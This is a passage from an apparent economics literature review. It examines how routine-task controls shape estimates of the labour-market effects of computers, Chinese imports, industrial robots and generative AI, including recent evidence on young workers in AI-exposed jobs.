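- **People.** Do the scores describe the workers in the sample, or an occupation in which most workers are older, more senior or employed elsewhere?
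- **Earlier years.** Is there a placebo estimate for a period before the technology, with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out an old trend as large as the main result?
- **Rivals.** Do the authors name the other shocks of the period and measure them, or at least calculate how strong an omitted one would have to be?

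## Results for computers, trade and robots

Controlling for routine work makes sense only if occupations with a lot of it were already losing jobs for reasons other than the shock being studied. Most of the evidence that they were comes from the spread of computers between the 1970s and the 2000s, and economists still dispute parts of it. Because of this evidence, later studies of imports, robots and early AI had to rule out the decline of routine work as another explanation for their results.

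### Computers and routine work

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, tested whether the industries that took up computers fastest also moved away from routine work fastest. They attached ratings from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to workers in census and household survey samples from 1960 to 1998. Because the ratings have no natural unit, they sorted workers into 1,120 groups by industry, sex and education and gave each group its percentile rank in the 1960 distribution. The average for each kind of work is therefore 50 in 1960, and a later average of 45 means that workers had moved into jobs with less of that kind of work.

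They then regressed the change in each of 140 industries on the growth between 1984 and 1997 in the share of its workers who used a computer. The table gives the additional change per decade, in percentile points, in an industry where computer use grew 10 percentage points a decade faster than elsewhere. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Kind of work | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
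| Routine cognitive | −0.39 (0.45) | −1.10 (0.54) | −1.39 (0.57) | −1.76 (0.55) |
| Routine manual | 0.42 (0.35) | −0.66 (0.48) | −0.59 (0.56) | −2.47 (0.58) |
| Non-routine analytical | 0.75 (0.53) | 0.91 (0.42) | 1.40 (0.50) | 1.20 (0.47) |
| Non-routine interactive | 0.76 (0.66) | 1.08 (0.57) | 1.72 (0.63) | 1.48 (0.55) |

Computer use rose by about 19 percentage points a decade in the average industry. At the 1990s estimate, a rise of that size corresponds to a 3.4-point fall in routine cognitive work, close to the average fall of 3.6 points within industries. But computer use accounted for only 7 percent of the variation across industries in how fast routine cognitive work declined.

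The 1960s column is a placebo test, since computers had little influence on most workplaces then. None of its estimates is statistically significant, but not all of them rule out a trend as large as the later estimates. For routine cognitive work, the 95 percent confidence interval in the 1960s runs from −1.3 to 0.5, which excludes the estimates for the 1980s and 1990s. For routine manual work, the interval excludes the 1990s estimate by a wide margin. For analytical work, the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.8 and contains every later estimate, so industries that later bought computers may already have been moving towards analytical work.

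The results also depend somewhat on the choice of ratings. When Autor and colleagues replaced each rating with a composite of several similar ones, the signs of the estimates mostly stayed the same, but routine cognitive work was significantly related to computer use only in the 1990s. Interactive work was significantly related to computer use even in the 1960s.

Industries that buy computers may also buy a lot of other equipment, so general mechanization could explain the shift away from routine work. Autor and colleagues examined this using investment data by decade. Computer investment per worker was associated with less routine work of both kinds, while total capital investment and capital per worker had small and mostly insignificant effects.

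Controlling for rising education is not a substitute for controlling for routine content, because computerizing industries shifted away from routine jobs even among workers with the same level of schooling. High-school graduates and people with some college education both moved out of these jobs. Shifts within education groups made up 92 percent of the decline in routine cognitive work that computer use could explain between 1980 and 1998.

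Autor and colleagues also compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary to see how the work within each occupation had changed. Occupations in which computer use grew quickly lost more of their routine cognitive content and gained more analytical and interactive content. They found no such pattern for routine manual work. As an example, they cite the Labor Department's career handbook, which in 1976 described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, and by 2000 described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

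The best-known estimate from Autor and colleagues is that task changes can explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Much of that share comes from changes within occupations. Movements between occupations that accompanied computer use explain 20 to 25 percent on their own. Autor and colleagues call the calculation illustrative because it treats computer use as an outside cause, although firms choose computers and tasks together.

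### After 1998

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, rebuilt these series and extended them to 2009.

| Average percentile of the 1960 distribution | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | 50.0 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
| Non-routine analytical | 50.0 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Non-routine interpersonal | 50.0 | 57.9 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
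| Non-routine manual | 50.0 | 45.2 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

Routine cognitive and routine manual work both continued to decline after 2000. Analytical and interpersonal work stopped growing, which Autor and Price describe as a puzzle. Non-routine manual work, which had been declining since 1960, rose slightly.

Analytical occupations grew strongly from 1980 to 2000 and then stalled, so a regression that assumes one steady trend from 1980 onwards would predict too much growth for them after 2000. Because occupations exposed to AI involve a lot of analytical work, the regression would attribute the shortfall to AI. Estimating a separate effect of each index in each period avoids this.

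Women left routine work much faster than men. Between 1980 and 2009, women's average for routine cognitive work fell from 56.6 to 36.9, while men's fell from 46.9 to 40.3. With data on individual workers, a researcher can let the effect of the routine indices differ by sex.

The two versions of the series agree more closely on some kinds of work than on others. For 1980, the original study has 51.8 for routine cognitive work and the update has 51.2, but for interpersonal work they have 53.3 and 57.9. The differences come partly from different surveys and partly from new occupation codes. Autor and Price do not think these differences matter much, but the differences shift a good part of the growth in interpersonal work from the 1980s to the 1970s. The decline in routine work depends far less on the choice of survey and occupation codes.

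Some economists also link the slow return of jobs after recent US recessions to the loss of routine work. If routine jobs disappear mainly in downturns, the pandemic recession may have sped up their decline shortly before ChatGPT appeared. This is another reason not to assume that routine employment follows a linear trend.

### Commuting zones, Europe and wages

Industries differ in many ways besides computer use, so Autor and Dorn (2013) compared local areas instead. They studied 722 commuting zones between 1980 and 2005 and measured each zone's specialization in routine work by its routine employment share, the fraction of its workers in highly routine occupations. A zone's current mix of jobs may reflect recent local events, so they also predicted its routine share from its industries in 1950.

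Commuting zones with more routine work at the start adopted computers faster. More of their workers without college degrees moved into service occupations such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care. Earnings grew at both ends of the local wage distribution, and more college graduates moved to these zones. Nationally, the share of hours worked in service occupations rose by 30 percent over the period. These results show that the routine share predicts what kinds of jobs a place gains and loses, but not that routine places lost jobs overall.

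Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, found the same shift away from middle-paid work in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. The share of total hours worked in the nine middle-paid occupations fell by 9.3 percentage points, while the share rose by 5.6 points in the eight best-paid occupations and by 3.7 points in the four worst-paid. Their model, in which routine-biased technological change and offshoring both affect demand for each occupation, accounted for much of the shift, both within and between industries.

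In this study, Goos and colleagues measured routine work with the RTI score from the 1977 Dictionary, standardized and converted to European occupation codes. They included offshorability as the rival explanation. To choose among several offshorability scores, they read news reports of European companies moving work abroad, identified the occupations affected in 415 cases, and checked which score predicted them best. The best predictor was a rating that trained coders had given to jobs in an American survey.

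The correlation between RTI and the offshoring rating is 0.46. By the omitted-variable formula, a regression that left out offshoring would therefore add almost half of offshoring's effect to the estimated effect of routine work. One regression can estimate both effects, since the correlation raises the standard errors by only about 13 percent. With just 21 occupations, however, a few of them can strongly influence the result.

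Goos and colleagues justify using American task scores in 16 countries by showing that occupations rank similarly by pay and education across those countries. However, an occupation can rank similarly in two countries and still involve different tasks.

In a 2011 version of the study, Goos and colleagues found that routinization was the most important cause of job polarization, offshoring played a smaller part, and changes in wage-setting institutions explained little. They also found that shifts in demand for products offset some of the job losses. Estimates for 238 European regions similarly suggest that technology that replaced routine work raised total demand for labour between 1999 and 2010, because the gains from higher product demand and local spending outweighed the direct losses.

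Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) studied 500 groups of American workers and measured automation partly by each group's share of routine jobs. The tasks that groups lost to automation explained 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure across these groups since 1980. The study has no separate control for routine work, but its results suggest how much a researcher may leave in the error term by ignoring it.

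### The dispute over polarization

The best-known objections come from Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz, who worked at two Washington think tanks, in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality* (2013). They dispute the claim that polarization explains why wages became more unequal, but take no strong view on whether jobs polarized.

Mishel and colleagues first criticize a chart that appears throughout this research. Economists rank occupations by their average wage in a base year, plot the change in each one's share of employment, and draw a smooth curve through the points. A U shape means that jobs grew at the top and bottom relative to the middle. The published charts usually show the curve without the points. When Mishel and colleagues added the points, the curve accounted for 21 percent of the variation between 1979 and 1989, 17 percent between 1989 and 2000,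 and 4 percent between 2000 and 2007. A quadratic curve has a statistically significant U shape in the first two periods but not in the third. In the 2000s, jobs grew a little at the very bottom of the scale and hardly at all in the upper half.

Mishel and colleagues also found that the timing of polarization depends on how changes in occupation codes are handled. The Current Population Survey changed its codes in 1983 and 2003, and reclassification made employment in some groups jump in those years. Mishel and colleagues replaced each jump with the average change in the surrounding years. After this correction, the curve for the 1980s also had a U shape, whereas earlier work based on the census had dated polarization to the 1990s. Without the correction, the curve for the 1980s explained only 4 percent of the variation. The 2003 change alone added about 1 percentage point to the share of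 service occupations, which rose by only 2.1 points between 1979 and 2007.

The link between employment growth and wage growth is weaker still. If technology raised demand for some occupations and cut it for others, pay should have risen most in the growing ones. Mishel and colleagues found that changes in an occupation's employment explained about 1 percent of the variation in its wage growth in the 1980s and less than 1 percent in the 1990s. In the 2000s the relationship was slightly negative. Service occupations got nearly all their pay rises in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and most of their employment growth came in the 2000s, when their pay was falling. Mishel and colleagues attribute growing inequality to a lower minimum wage, weaker unions, globalization and high unemployment.

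Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn later questioned the use of occupational averages at all, because a "middle-wage occupation" may contain many people on low or high pay. They instead grouped individual workers into fixed bands of real hourly pay and followed the share in each band from 1973. The share in the middle shrank, but mostly because more people earned high wages, and the share on low wages fell slightly. They also traced the apparent growth of low-wage occupations before 2002 to changes in the occupation codes.

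Part of this criticism is not about whether routine content is a useful control. Bands of real pay measure earnings, and a low-paid band can empty because wages rise, even if tasks stay the same. The U-shaped curve fits poorly because an occupation's initial wage is a poor predictor of its growth. Routine content may be a better predictor, since electricians and office clerks can earn similar wages while doing very different work.

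Mishel and colleagues point out that middle-wage occupations have been declining since at least the 1950s, long before computers could have caused it. Routine work began to decline later, closer to the arrival of computers. Autor and colleagues found that both routine cognitive and routine manual work increased during the 1960s, when factory jobs were already shrinking as a share of employment but clerical work was growing.

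Defenders of the task model can reply that average pay can rise in an occupation that is losing jobs, as the example of accounting clerks shows. Weak correlations between jobs and wages are therefore less damaging to the model. But the model is also harder to refute, because it allows almost any movement in an occupation's average pay.

All sides agree that employment in middle-wage occupations fell. Growth in low-wage occupations is much less certain, and its size and timing depend on how occupation codes are treated. The weakest claim is that these job changes explain the changes in overall wage inequality in each decade. Mishel and colleagues have largely undermined that claim where it rests on charts of occupations. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) avoid several of these objections by comparing groups of workers instead of relying on average pay in occupations. Trade or weaker unions could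 still have hurt the same groups, so the estimate depends on how well the study separates those causes.

For a study of employment, only the findings about jobs matter, and even there the size of the effect is uncertain. The aggregate decline of routine work from 1980 to 2009 is well established, but single ratings of automation and repetition hardly predicted which occupations grew between 2005 and 2015. A researcher should therefore estimate the effect of the indices in the study's own data and period, because using a coefficient from the 1990s would ignore that the pattern had already weakened by the 2000s.

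### Imports from China

Trade and computers both reduced factory employment in the United States, and Autor, Dorn and the trade economist Gordon Hanson tried to separate their effects. Their 2013 study covered 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2007. They measured each zone's exposure to trade by the growth in Chinese imports per worker in the industries the zone specialized in. American demand could also drive imports, so they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's own growth.

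They controlled for each zone's share of workers in routine occupations and its average offshorability score, both measured at the start of each decade. The table gives the estimated change in manufacturing employment, in percentage points of the working-age population, for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade.

| Other controls | Without routine share and offshorability | With both |
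|---|---|---|
| Initial manufacturing share and region | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| The same, plus education, immigration and women's employment | −0.51 | −0.60 |

Adding the two task measures increased the estimated import effect by 4 percent in the first row and 17 percent in the second. If routine work had been the real cause of the losses, the estimate should have shrunk.

A noisy control is unlikely to explain why the import estimate moved so little, because the routine share strongly predicted the decline in manufacturing. With all the controls in place, each additional percentage point of routine employment went with a decline about 0.25 percentage points larger (standard error 0.06). The offshorability score had no clear effect. The import estimate changed little because, among zones with similar amounts of manufacturing, exposure to Chinese goods had little to do with how routine the jobs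 were. The routine share and the offshorability score entered the regression at the same time, so the table does not show how much each contributed to the change.

In 2015 the same three economists studied routine work and imports together from 1980 onward, using each as a control for the other. The two shocks mostly hit different places. Chinese competition affected areas that made labour-intensive goods, such as parts of the South, while areas with many routine jobs included large cities full of office workers as well as factory towns.

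Zones exposed to imports lost manufacturing jobs and had lower overall employment, especially among people without college degrees. Zones with many routine jobs had no net fall in employment, but their jobs polarized, both in manufacturing and outside it. Over time the effects of trade grew, and those of technology shifted from factory production to information processing in offices.

Displaced clerks and machine operators often find other jobs nearby, so a commuting zone's routine share may matter little in a regression on total local employment. It matters much more when the outcome is employment in particular occupations or in manufacturing.

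Commuting zones are good for separating the effects of trade and technology because the two shocks affected different areas. But the shocks may not be independent causes of job loss in every firm. A manager facing Chinese competition may respond by automating, and zone-level estimates attribute the jobs lost that way to imports.

### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 study of industrial robots used the same 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. It calculated each zone's exposure from its industries and the number of robots those industries had adopted, using European adoption to predict the American pattern. One additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

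The task control was again a zone's share of routine jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo also considered imports from China and Mexico, offshoring, computers and the total amount of capital, and concluded that the effect of robots was distinct from all of them. This fits the low correlation (0.11) between robots and routine jobs across zones. Even if one standard deviation of the routine share had half the effect of one standard deviation of robot exposure, leaving out the routine share would change the robot estimate by only about 6 percent (0.5 × 0.11).

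The correlation is low, even though robots do routine manual work, because the routine share counts all routine jobs, and most of these were in offices, shops or factories with few robots. Car manufacturers used far more robots than any other industry. A zone's share of routine manual work alone would be a stricter control, but it could absorb part of the effect under study.

Robots are concentrated in a few industries, which is a more serious threat to the estimate of their effect on employment than routine work is. If American car makers were losing ground for other reasons, commuting zones that built cars would have lost jobs even without robots. Occupational indices cannot remove this bias, because an assembler in a car plant has the same scores as one in a furniture factory. Controlling for industry or leaving out the car industry addresses it directly.

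### AI before chatbots

Studies of AI that end before November 2022 mostly cover machine learning for prediction, such as recognizing images, forecasting sales or screening applications. These systems learn from examples, so they can do some work that nobody could write down as rules. The link between routine content and automation is therefore weaker for them than for computers.

Acemoglu, Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Restrepo studied nearly all online job adverts in the United States from 2010 to 2018. They used several scores built by other researchers to calculate how suitable each establishment's work was for AI, based on the mix of occupations it was hiring for at the start of the period. Establishments with more suitable work posted more adverts for AI specialists, hired fewer people for other jobs and changed the skills they asked for.

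"Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: Evidence from Online Vacancies" could not detect any effect of AI on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries, although hiring declined at exposed establishments. The difference is understandable, because few firms had adopted AI by 2018 and people whom one establishment did not hire could work at another. The control for routine task content matters less for the aggregate result, since there was no large negative estimate for it to explain. It matters more for the decline in hiring, because a firm with many clerical vacancies in 2010 may have been cutting clerical jobs with ordinary software.

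Alessandra Bonfiglioli, Rosario Crinò, Gino Gancia and Ioannis Papadakis found a more negative result for commuting zones between 2000 and 2020. They measured exposure to AI by the growth of AI-related professions and predicted it from each zone's industries and the national adoption of AI in those industries. Employment grew less in more exposed zones. The losses were largest for low-skilled and production workers and came more from services than from manufacturing, while the highest-paid workers gained. They report that AI's effect differs from that of other capital and technologies.

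Their exposure measure contains no task ratings, so exposure and controls are not built from the same O*NET scales. Exposure can still be correlated with routine work through a zone's industries. Finance and business services hired many AI specialists and had long employed many clerks whose jobs computers could do. A zone that specialized in those industries in 2000 would have been losing clerical jobs for a decade before machine learning was widely used. The natural way to deal with this is to control for the zone's routine cognitive content at the start of the period, with a separate effect in each decade.

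The results for 2010 to 2018 and for 2000 to 2020 do not necessarily conflict. The first study compared national occupations and industries. The second covered a longer period and compared places, where job losses in one sector can also reduce spending in local shops and restaurants. But a measure based on the number of AI specialists may also reflect the growth of technology companies, in which case the estimated employment losses include other effects of those companies and their products on the local economy.

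## Results for generative AI

Computers made analysts, engineers and managers more productive, so a high score for non-routine analytical work used to suggest that an occupation was safe from automation. Language models now do much of that work themselves. As of late 2026, they write and test software, draft reports, analyse data and carry out long sequences of steps in a web browser or an office program. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The models learned this work from examples, so nobody had to write down rules for it.

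Generative AI models are also improving fast. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks that leading models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. People increasingly give the models long jobs instead of single questions. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* uses data from OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to more than 400 models. Requests in which a model used an outside tool accounted for almost none of the text processed there in early 2024 and about half by April 2026.

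Controls for task content have a different role in studies of generative AI than in studies of robots or imports, where the routine indices represent a competing cause of job losses. The workers exposed to generative AI include clerks, whose jobs had been declining for decades, and programmers and analysts, whose jobs had been growing. The indices have to control for both trends, but the analytical index can also absorb some of AI's own effect once models start doing analytical work.

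### Exposure scores and the five indices

Most studies of generative AI take their exposure scores from Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, whose 2023 ratings also underlie Anthropic's measure. When Frank and colleagues averaged these scores within 22 broad occupational groups, construction and extraction scored lowest, at 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and computer and mathematical occupations scored highest, at 0.74. Office support, business and finance, and engineering were also highly exposed. Comparing these scores with Acemoglu and Autor's averages for similar groups implies that exposure rises with the analytical and routine cognitive indices and falls with the two manual ones.

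A single routine score hides this pattern. Gan scored how much of each occupation's work a 2026 model could do. Among white-collar occupations this measure has a correlation of 0.80 with the Eloundou scores but only −0.07 with routine task intensity. Suppose that exposure X has correlations ρ_RC and ρ_NRA with the routine cognitive and analytical indices, and that the two indices have a correlation of r with each other. Then

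Corr(X, RC − NRA) = (ρ_RC − ρ_NRA) / √(2 − 2r).

The result is zero whenever the two correlations are equal, even if both are large. Exposure may therefore be related to task content even when the result is close to zero, such as −0.07, so a study should report the correlation with each index separately.

Share prices give a different ranking. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* scores occupations by how closely their employers' share prices follow growth in AI use. An occupation one standard deviation higher on non-routine interpersonal work scores 0.16 standard deviations higher, while one that is one standard deviation higher on analytical work scores 0.17 lower. Investors may expect AI to help firms more when their staff persuade, teach and advise than when they analyse. These are expectations about companies, though, and OpenRouter's customers include an unusually large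 share of software developers.

The correlations also depend on how the exposure score is constructed. Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models rate every O*NET task again, this time for a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software. The largest difference from the 2023 ratings came from tasks that AI could speed up only with software that nobody has built yet. If those tasks get half credit, as in 2023, and the ratings are calibrated to actual use of Claude, the new index counts fewer exposed workers than the old one, but if they get no credit, it counts more. The calibration also shifts exposure towards legal, financial and analytical work, which would strengthen the correlation with the analytical index. Many employment studies published in 2026 still use the 2023 scores.

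### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known employment result comes from the records of ADP, which processes payroll for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in the November 2025 version of their paper that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent in relative terms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used nine more months of data and estimated the gap at 19 percent in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Firms adjusted headcount much more than pay, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it.

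The 2025 estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues controls for changes that affected each firm as a whole, so a company that cut all its staff equally would not add to the gap. The result held when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), the pattern also remains after controlling for changes in interest rates and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive indicators and do not present them as causal estimates.

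Comparing age groups within an occupation controls for some older trends without task indices. If demand for customer service staff falls by the same proportion at every age, young workers' employment does not fall relative to that of their older colleagues. But employers often shrink an occupation by hiring less before dismissing anyone, and slower hiring affects young people first. A long-running decline in routine work could therefore create an age gap even without AI.

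A rough calculation suggests that the older decline in routine work is too small to explain most of the gap. In Gan's data for white-collar workers of all ages, one standard deviation more routine intensity was associated with 1.6 percent slower employment growth a year in 2022–2024, the steepest of the three periods Gan compared. Over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to June 2026, that adds up to less than 6 percent. The exposed occupations are probably not a full standard deviation more routine than the rest, given the correlation of −0.07 between exposure and routine intensity. To produce a gap of 19 percent, routine decline would have to affect young workers several times as strongly as everyone else.

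Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and in earlier downturns. They classified industries by the exposure of their staff and calculated

R = [ln(young, exposed) − ln(young, other)] − [ln(older, exposed) − ln(older, other)],

where each term is the logarithm of employment in that group. Young workers were aged 22 to 24 and older workers 35 to 44. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, R fell by 0.178, or about 16 percent. Young employment fell by 0.143 log points in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 elsewhere. Older employment rose slightly in exposed industries, which accounts for most of the contrast with the past: in the periods after the 2001 and 2008 recessions R fell by similar amounts (0.168 and 0.193), but exposed industries then lost workers of both ages.

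Generative AI did not exist in 2001 or 2008, so a gap of this size can arise when white-collar hiring weakens for other reasons. That does not explain the recent gap, which was larger than in most periods without a downturn. Meng and Chen also found that the size of the gap depends on the data. In the Current Population Survey, which records occupations, the national gap was 0.127. It shrank to 0.020, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when each combination of occupation, state and month had equal weight.

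Evidence from individual firms avoids some of these problems. Gan reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used the career histories of about 65 million American workers and identified firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Within a year and a half of early 2023, junior employment at those firms had fallen about 9 percent relative to other firms. The firms hired fewer juniors but did not lose more of them, and senior employment did not depart from its earlier trend. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect junior hiring, such as having expanded too quickly during the pandemic.

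Unemployment figures show less damage. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026 because they thought this might be the first year with enough AI use at work for an effect to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. The payroll gap could still be real, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

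### Decline before ChatGPT

If language models harmed employment, the harm should have started after employers could use them. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment claims began rising in early 2022 and levelled off in the quarters after ChatGPT's launch, although adoption was growing. They also followed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts. These gaps also opened before late 2022.

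An earlier AI product is unlikely to explain the rise in unemployment risk. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, became generally available in June 2022, but it could not have affected legal or office workers, whose risk rose at about the same time as programmers'. Frank and colleagues also measured how much of each graduate's coursework covered material that language models can handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found work faster, and those who entered highly exposed jobs earned more in their first job. If AI had made those skills worthless, these graduates should have taken longer to find work and earned less.

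The timing does not rule out a later effect, since a decline that began for one reason can continue for another. Frank and colleagues point out that models were improving before the launch and that employers respond to what they expect from AI as well as to current products, so no single date separates the periods before and after AI. Claims for computing workers did rise after the launch in a few states, including California and Washington. The claims data also leave out most people who have never held a job, and they stop in October 2025, before the payroll gap reached 19 percent.

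It is less clear whether interest rates explain the early start. In the claims data, the post-launch effect of AI exposure disappeared once it could vary with the policy rate. Gan controlled for the share of each occupation's jobs in industries sensitive to interest rates and got a small, insignificant coefficient. Frank and colleagues studied monthly movements in unemployment, whereas Gan studied employment over six years, a period in which a temporary shock would matter less.

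### Doing the work and checking it

Gan scores tasks on how much they involve producing a first version of something, which the paper calls execution, to test whether people who produce work are more vulnerable than people who judge it. A language model scored all 19,265 O*NET task statements, with writing code or drafting a report at the high end and auditing or approving at the low end. In a random sample of 200 tasks, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human raters and predicted that average better than any single rater did.

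Execution differs from routine work, although the two have a correlation of 0.43 among white-collar occupations. Physicists and mathematicians do non-routine execution, while accountants and proofreaders do a lot of routine checking. Programmers and insurance underwriters are both highly exposed to AI, but programmers mainly produce and underwriters mainly judge.

The next table shows how much more slowly white-collar occupations grew, in percent a year, when their execution share or Eloundou exposure score was 0.1 higher. The regression includes both measures and routine intensity.

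| | 2012–16 | 2016–19 | 2019–22 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution share | −1.05 | −1.25 | −1.00 | −1.16 |
| Eloundou exposure | −0.45 | −0.72 | −0.54 | −0.89 |

Execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly in every period, and Gan found no break after 2022. The test for a break is weak, because it could detect only a change nearly as large as the slope. But the pattern also appears in the two periods before the pandemic, so it is older than generative AI.

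Occupations more exposed to AI were already growing more slowly than others in 2012–16, with a slope about half as steep as the one after 2022, so crediting the whole recent slope to AI would overstate its effect. The slope has also steepened. Gan used figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had recalculated with its new method, to avoid the 2021 break in the series, and found slopes of −0.56 in 2016–19, −0.35 in 2019–22 and −0.89 in 2022–25. The 2022–25 slope differs significantly from the 2019–22 slope but not from the 2016–19 slope. Gan does not attribute the steepening to AI.

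The choice of routine index affects the results even though the two versions are highly correlated. Gan's baseline index subtracts abstract work from routine work. The alternative follows Acemoglu and Autor exactly, adding the two routine indices and subtracting the three non-routine ones. The versions have a correlation of 0.89, so about a fifth of the variation in either is unrelated to the other. This difference shrank the execution coefficient from −0.70 to −0.45, as described earlier, although the coefficient remained significant.

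Gan also combined O*NET's own ratings for checking information against standards, monitoring, inspecting, guiding subordinates, coaching and consulting. This composite had a correlation of 0.41 with employment growth, compared with −0.22 for execution, and added about five times as much explanatory power when both were in the full regression. Guiding subordinates and coaching are two of the three scales in the non-routine interpersonal index. Part of the apparent negative effect of producing first versions therefore reflected growth in jobs that involve managing and developing people, work that the Acemoglu–Autor indices already measure.

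Occupational family fixed effects account for most of the rest, cutting the coefficient to −0.14. Gan also split occupations at the median in execution and in observed use of Claude. Only the group above the median on both shrank between 2022 and 2025, by 4.6 percent on average, while the other three groups grew. This was the one result that survived the controls. With family effects, capability and routine intensity held constant, the group still did 5.6 percent worse than occupations low on both measures. But a third of the group consists of office support jobs, and some of the use of Claude may have come after the job cuts.

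Average wages, by contrast, grew faster in execution-heavy occupations. This could mean that lower-paid workers left first or that the remaining work requires more expertise, as with accounting clerks. Either way, average pay is a poor guide to whether demand for these workers fell.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Gan's post-2022 comparisons do not control for remote work, which could matter because occupations more exposed to generative AI also tend to be more exposed to remote work. Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two exposures across 683 detailed occupations. They measure remote-work exposure by the share of an occupation's job adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work at least one day a week. Software developers, technical writers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, while electricians, janitors and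 construction labourers rank near the bottom.

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because juniors need supervision and learn from the people around them. In Lambert and Schindler's model, the value of a junior worker to the firm is

V_J = (m + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ).

Here m is the junior's yearly output minus pay and the cost of senior colleagues' time, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is the value of a senior, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose m is $2,000, V_S is $100,000, r is 5 percent and δ is 25 percent. With λ at 20 percent, the junior is worth $44,000. If working from home halves the speed of learning, λ falls to 10 percent and the junior is worth $30,000, so the firm hires fewer juniors and more seniors. Working from home also lowers m if it makes supervision more difficult.

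In the earlier example of an omitted variable, which compared occupations within states, the AI estimate for the junior share of new hires shrank by about 70 percent once the regression included remote work. Lambert and Schindler found a similar drop when they compared firms (from −1.59 to −0.45 percentage points). The remote-work estimate changed little in both comparisons. In a second dataset of 407 million job adverts, the AI estimate for the share asking for three years' experience or less changed sign.

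The remote-work effect is fairly large. By 2025, hiring of financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior workers by about one in twenty new hires, relative to hiring of construction carpenters. Lambert and Schindler also matched firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021–22 with firms that had not but had similar exposure to both technologies. Junior hiring and entry-level adverts later fell by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had offered it.

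The result held in most checks. In Britain, both exposures predicted less junior hiring in the comparison across occupations. Dropping office support shrank the remote-work estimate from −1.42 to −1.11. With other measures of each exposure, remote work had the larger coefficient in 21 of 24 combinations, and two of the three exceptions used an older index of which jobs people could do at home.

Measurement error in the AI score could make remote work appear to be the cause of the decline even if AI were the real cause, if the remote-work score is more accurate. In simulations where AI caused the whole decline, adding as much noise as signal to the AI score led to the wrong conclusion less than 5 percent of the time. But these simulations tested only random noise. Remote jobs are mostly done on computers, where workers can also use AI most easily, so the remote-work score may partly measure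 where firms adopted AI. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable data on actual AI adoption to check this.

Their main equation also contains none of the five indices. They calculate that an omitted variable that explained 4 to 8 percent of the remaining variation in both remote-work exposure and the outcome would remove the remote-work effect. Analytical and routine cognitive content are obvious candidates, since people who work remotely do a lot of both. In the firm comparison, trends before 2020 were flat, so a slow decline in clerical hiring is a less likely explanation there.

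Later evidence on remote work is mixed. Lambert and Schindler report an estimate by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll gap remained when remotable occupations were excluded, and it widened in 2026. That widening is easier to attribute to a technology that was still spreading than to a change in working arrangements in 2020–22, although firms may have changed their hiring policies slowly.

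Lambert and Schindler report results on the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025 and do not claim that AI has no effect on jobs. AI could have reduced or increased work for both groups without changing that mix.

### From exposure to actual use

An exposure score predicts who could use AI, not who does. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, compared exposure with actual use in a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Twelve percent used generative AI at work, ranging from 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth of workers to nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth.

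| Held constant | Extra probability of using AI per standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| Country, age, sex and foreign birth | 10.1 percentage points |
| The above, education, seniority and computer use | 6.6 points |
| The above, employment status, workplace size and industry | 4.9 points |

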